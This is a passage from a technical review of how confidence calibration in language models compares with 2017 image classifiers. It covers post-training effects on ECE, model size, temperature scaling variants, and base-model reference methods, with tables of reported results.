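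They attribute this to a limit on how accurate a calibrated model can be. Overfitting could also explain it. Accuracy on school science questions from a different source rose by only 2 points, so much of what the model learned was specific to the training sources. In the 2017 training run, accuracy on test images also improved while the probabilities got worse. The error rate on the 3,000 training questions would help to decide between the two explanations, since overfitting implies that it was close to zero.

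Overfitting in SFT is unlikely to be the main cause of overconfidence in chat models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested Llama 3.1 8B after successive stages of post-training on medical multiple-choice questions. ECE was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. The base version of the closely related Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.095. SFT therefore raised ECE by perhaps 5 percentage points and DPO by another 10, while RLVR, which rewards right answers, added almost nothing on these questions.

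### Size, weight decay and normalisation

Deeper and wider classifiers were worse calibrated in 2017, but base language models show no such trend. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relationship between semantic calibration and accuracy. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often keep training details secret.

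Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, a small and a large one from each of three families. The last column shows the chat model's ECE divided by its error rate, which would be 100% for a model that is always certain.

| Family | Base ECE, small and large | Chat ECE, small and large | Chat ECE as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 0.066, 0.057 | 0.167, 0.109 | 54%, 53% |
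| Qwen3 (4B, 30B) | 0.043, 0.040 | 0.242, 0.137 | 89%, 82% |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | 0.062, 0.103 | 0.421, 0.245 | about 100%, 96% |

The larger chat model had a much lower ECE in every family, mainly because it made fewer errors. This assumes that the figures cover only the chosen answers, which seems likely. Relative to their error rates, the larger models were almost as overconfident as the smaller ones. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, ECE rose from 11% of the error rate for LeNet to 59% for the 110-layer ResNet.

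ECE also falls with size in other tests of chat models. In the 2025 study by Luo and colleagues, it fell with each increase in size on the medical questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, report 0.207, 0.167 and 0.113 on MMLU for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.238 for the 14-billion-parameter model, which is probably a copying error, since the paper gives the same figure for Gemma 3 27B. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, since developers may train each model in a family differently.

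The other two factors from 2017 are harder to check. Language models generally don't use batch normalisation, which adjusts signals using statistics from a whole batch of examples. They adjust each token's signals separately, so the 2017 result doesn't carry over directly. Weight decay could still matter, but none of the studies discussed so far varied it in a language model. If it worked in 2017 by restraining a network that had already fitted its data, it should matter less in a single pass through new text and more in fine-tuning that repeats the same data.

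### Why one temperature can repair a chat model

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried the 2017 cure, temperature scaling, on a chat model trained with RLHF. The model looked badly miscalibrated on three sets of questions, but dividing its scores by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on all three.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe an apparent paradox in temperature scaling. Developers usually fit the temperature with log loss, the same loss that trained the classifier, so it is unclear why anything was left to correct. The standard answer is that the network overfitted its training examples, while the temperature is a single number fitted on new examples and can hardly overfit. They caution that the full explanation is more complex, because in some theoretical models calibration doesn't worsen steadily as the number of parameters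 grows. The paradox doesn't arise for chat models, because preference training and rewards for right answers optimize objectives other than log loss on reference text.

The formula for the best model under RLHF shows when a temperature can work. Suppose the reward only repeats the preferences that the starting model already had, as in the earlier example of a 60/40 split. The odds between two answers then become

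new odds = (starting odds)^(1 + 1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for change. Raising the odds to a power multiplies the difference between the two scores by that power, so dividing the scores by T = 1 + 1/β restores the original probabilities exactly. With β at 0.1, training turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 86 to 1, and a temperature of 11 turns them back.

In this simplified case, preference training has the same effect as running the starting model at a temperature below 1. Kadavath and colleagues mention a consistent result from an earlier test of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored about the same as a base model run at a lower temperature.

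Real rewards also add preferences that the starting model lacked, which a single temperature can't remove. Heavy training can also erase differences in confidence between questions. Suppose the starting model gave its answer a probability of 60% on half the questions and 90% on the rest, and was calibrated on both. If training raises every probability to 99.9%, a temperature can lower them all to 75%, the average accuracy, but can't separate the two groups again. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

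### Different temperatures for different tasks and tokens

How well a single temperature calibrates a model depends heavily on the examples used to fit it. The table lists the 2017 ResNet and chat models from three studies. Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the three models after the ResNet, and Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested Olmo 2. The Llama 2 results come from *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

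| Model | Examples used to fit the temperature | Test | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | MMLU | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU | MMLU | 0.167 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | MMLU | 0.238 | 0.052 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Three exam sets | Same three sets | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Three exam sets | ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 |
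| Llama 2 7B | Chat replies | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 |
| Llama 2 7B | Chat replies | Trivia | 0.221 | 0.187 |

On MMLU, the temperature removed 78% to 86% of the calibration error, not far below the 92% for the ResNet. For Olmo 2, it removed 57% on the mixture of three exam sets, perhaps because each set needed a different temperature, and only 12% on science questions from elsewhere. The temperatures fitted on chat replies helped little on either test.

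Xie, Chen and colleagues explain the last result by the makeup of ordinary text. Only a few tokens in a reply carry the answer or a fact, while most carry grammar and phrasing, so a single temperature fitted on all of them mostly suits the grammar and phrasing. They trained a small extra layer to predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state, using general instructions and replies rather than questions from the tests. Llama 2 7B's ECE fell to 0.125 on MMLU and 0.069 on trivia. On TruthfulQA it fell from 0.507 to 0.197, compared with 0.492 for a single temperature. The method helped an early Qwen chat model little on trivia, lowering its ECE from 0.272 to 0.254.

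Much of this gain came from a new loss. When the model's top token matches the reference text, the loss is ordinary log loss with a weight of 1 − α. When it doesn't match, the loss has a weight of α and pulls the probabilities of all tokens towards equality. If the top token is right with probability p, the best probability to give it is almost exactly

(1 − α)p / ((1 − α)p + α(1 − p))

which equals p when α is 0.5. At α = 0.6, a token that is right half the time would get only 40%, and Xie, Chen and colleagues did see signs of underconfidence as they raised this weight. With ordinary log loss, separate temperatures for each token gave an ECE of 0.226 on MMLU. Less than a third of the improvement from 0.270 to 0.125 therefore came from letting the temperature vary, and the rest from the new loss. A single temperature fitted with the new loss might do fairly well too.

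*Thermometer* (2024) adjusts the temperature to each task instead of each token. It trains an auxiliary network on many tasks to predict a temperature from a language model's internal features, and averages the predictions over a task's questions. Training the network requires correct answers, but it can then predict a temperature for a new task from the questions alone.

A study about speeding up large models suggests that the best temperature for a token is hard to predict. It concerned *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. This works better when the two models' probabilities match. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that using the ideal temperature for each token would bring the probabilities much closer than using one temperature per task. Choosing only between 0 and 1 for each token would give 70% to 76% of that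 benefit. But networks trained to predict these temperatures did no better than a single temperature, and sometimes did slightly worse.

Temperature scaling can also fail on highly accurate models. Mattei and Loureiro show that if a model makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which would make the model completely certain of every answer. Fitting the temperature on a small or easy set of examples can therefore increase overconfidence. They suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, which prevents this but also stops the method from correcting underconfidence.

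### The base model as a reference

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. In a 2025 study, Luo and colleagues instead used questions without known answers. They chose the temperature that brought a chat model's probabilities closest to those of its base model, which is usually better calibrated.

Matching the two models on every question made the chat model underconfident. When they choose different answers, the base model's probabilities are weak evidence of whether the chat model is right. With two options, if the chat model chooses A and the base model gives A only 30%, no temperature can bring the chat model's confidence in A below 50%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues state the result for any number of options, but with more than two it needs an extra condition. To avoid this underconfidence, they used only the questions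 on which both models chose the same answer.

The table compares their method with ordinary temperature scaling, which uses known answers. The figures are average ECEs over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

| Chat model | No correction | Base model as reference | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
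| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The method matched ordinary temperature scaling without using labelled answers, partly because ordinary scaling had few labelled questions per subject to fit a temperature on. It also worked with base models from other developers. With each of three small open base models, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080.

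The method was less successful in the 2026 study. On MMLU as a whole, it left Gemma 3 27B with an ECE of 0.168, compared with 0.052 for a temperature fitted on known answers. Luo and colleagues examined the predictions they got by reading an answer from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, in both its base and chat versions. When the two versions agreed on the final answer, their layers also made similar predictions, and the chat version was just more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their predictions diverged sharply at a middle layer.

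The 2026 method therefore uses questions on which the models agree as well as those on which they disagree. When they disagree, it compares how gradually each model settles on an answer after the layer where they diverge, rather than the answers themselves. This lowered Gemma's ECE to 0.052, matching the result obtained with known answers. The method still applies one temperature to all questions, so a single temperature was enough on multiple-choice tests, and the difficulty was finding it.

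### Why a temperature can't correct what a model writes

A temperature can't correct a stated percentage, because it changes how often a model writes each figure but not how accurate the answers given with that figure are. Suppose a model writes "90%" in seven replies out of ten and "50%" in the other three, and half its answers are right. Its stated confidence averages 78%. If a temperature of 2 affects only the choice between these two figures, the model writes "90%" about 60% of the time, and the average falls to 74%. Even an infinite temperature would lower it only to 70%, which is above the model's 50% accuracy.

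Changing the figures after the model has written them works better. For example, a developer can measure the accuracy of answers with a stated confidence of 90% and replace that figure with the measured accuracy. A developer can also apply the temperature formula to the figure, treating it as the probability of "right" as opposed to "wrong". But this can only pull 90% towards 50%, never below, so it can't calibrate a model that states 90% on an exam where it gets one question in five right.

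Raising the temperature while a model writes also changes the text. If the best next token has a probability of 95% and 50,000 others share the remaining 5% equally, a temperature of 2 lowers the best token's probability to about 2%. The effect is smaller in real models, which spread the remainder less evenly, but a temperature that corrects the probabilities of four answer letters can still make longer text much worse. Developers can avoid this by using the corrected probabilities only to measure confidence and generating text at the usual temperature.

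Changing the temperature never changes a classifier's answer, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising it always increases the classifier's uncertainty. Neither guarantee extends to the meaning of generated text. For example, a model might give three wordings of "Paris" a probability of 20% each, for a total of 60%, and one wording of "Lyon" 40%. If each wording is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises Lyon to 57% and puts it ahead of Paris. Mattei and Loureiro also show that a higher temperature doesn't always make text more varied. A model might begin 90% of its replies with a word that can lead to a hundred endings, and the rest with a word that leads to only one. A higher temperature makes the second word more common and can leave the replies less varied.

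### The two cases side by side

The contrast is clearest between the classifiers of 2017 and base language models, which are trained with the same loss function but differ in how often training repeats the same data.

The difference between language models and older classifiers is less clear after post-training. The rewards used to train chat models can keep favouring certainty after the model has found the right answer, as log loss does on images that a classifier already labels correctly.

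Training on fresh images stops favoring excess certainty in an image classifier, but training on fresh questions doesn't have this effect on a language model whose reward depends only on whether its answer is right. This kind of overconfidence can occur without overfitting, so preventing overfitting won't cure it.

| | Image classifiers of 2017 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of confidence | Probability of the chosen label | Token likelihood, semantic confidence, P(True) or stated confidence, which often differ |
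| Training objective | Log loss on labels, with many passes through the same images | Base models: log loss on mostly new text. Chat models: also human preferences and rewards for right answers |
| When overconfidence appears | Late in training, after the network has fitted its images | Mostly after post-training, though base models can also state confidence that is too high |
| Effect of size | Larger networks were worse calibrated | No consistent harm in base models; lower ECE in larger chat models, mainly from fewer errors |
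| Effect of one temperature | Removed most of the error | Removes most of it on multiple-choice questions like those used to fit it, often much less elsewhere; can't correct stated confidence |
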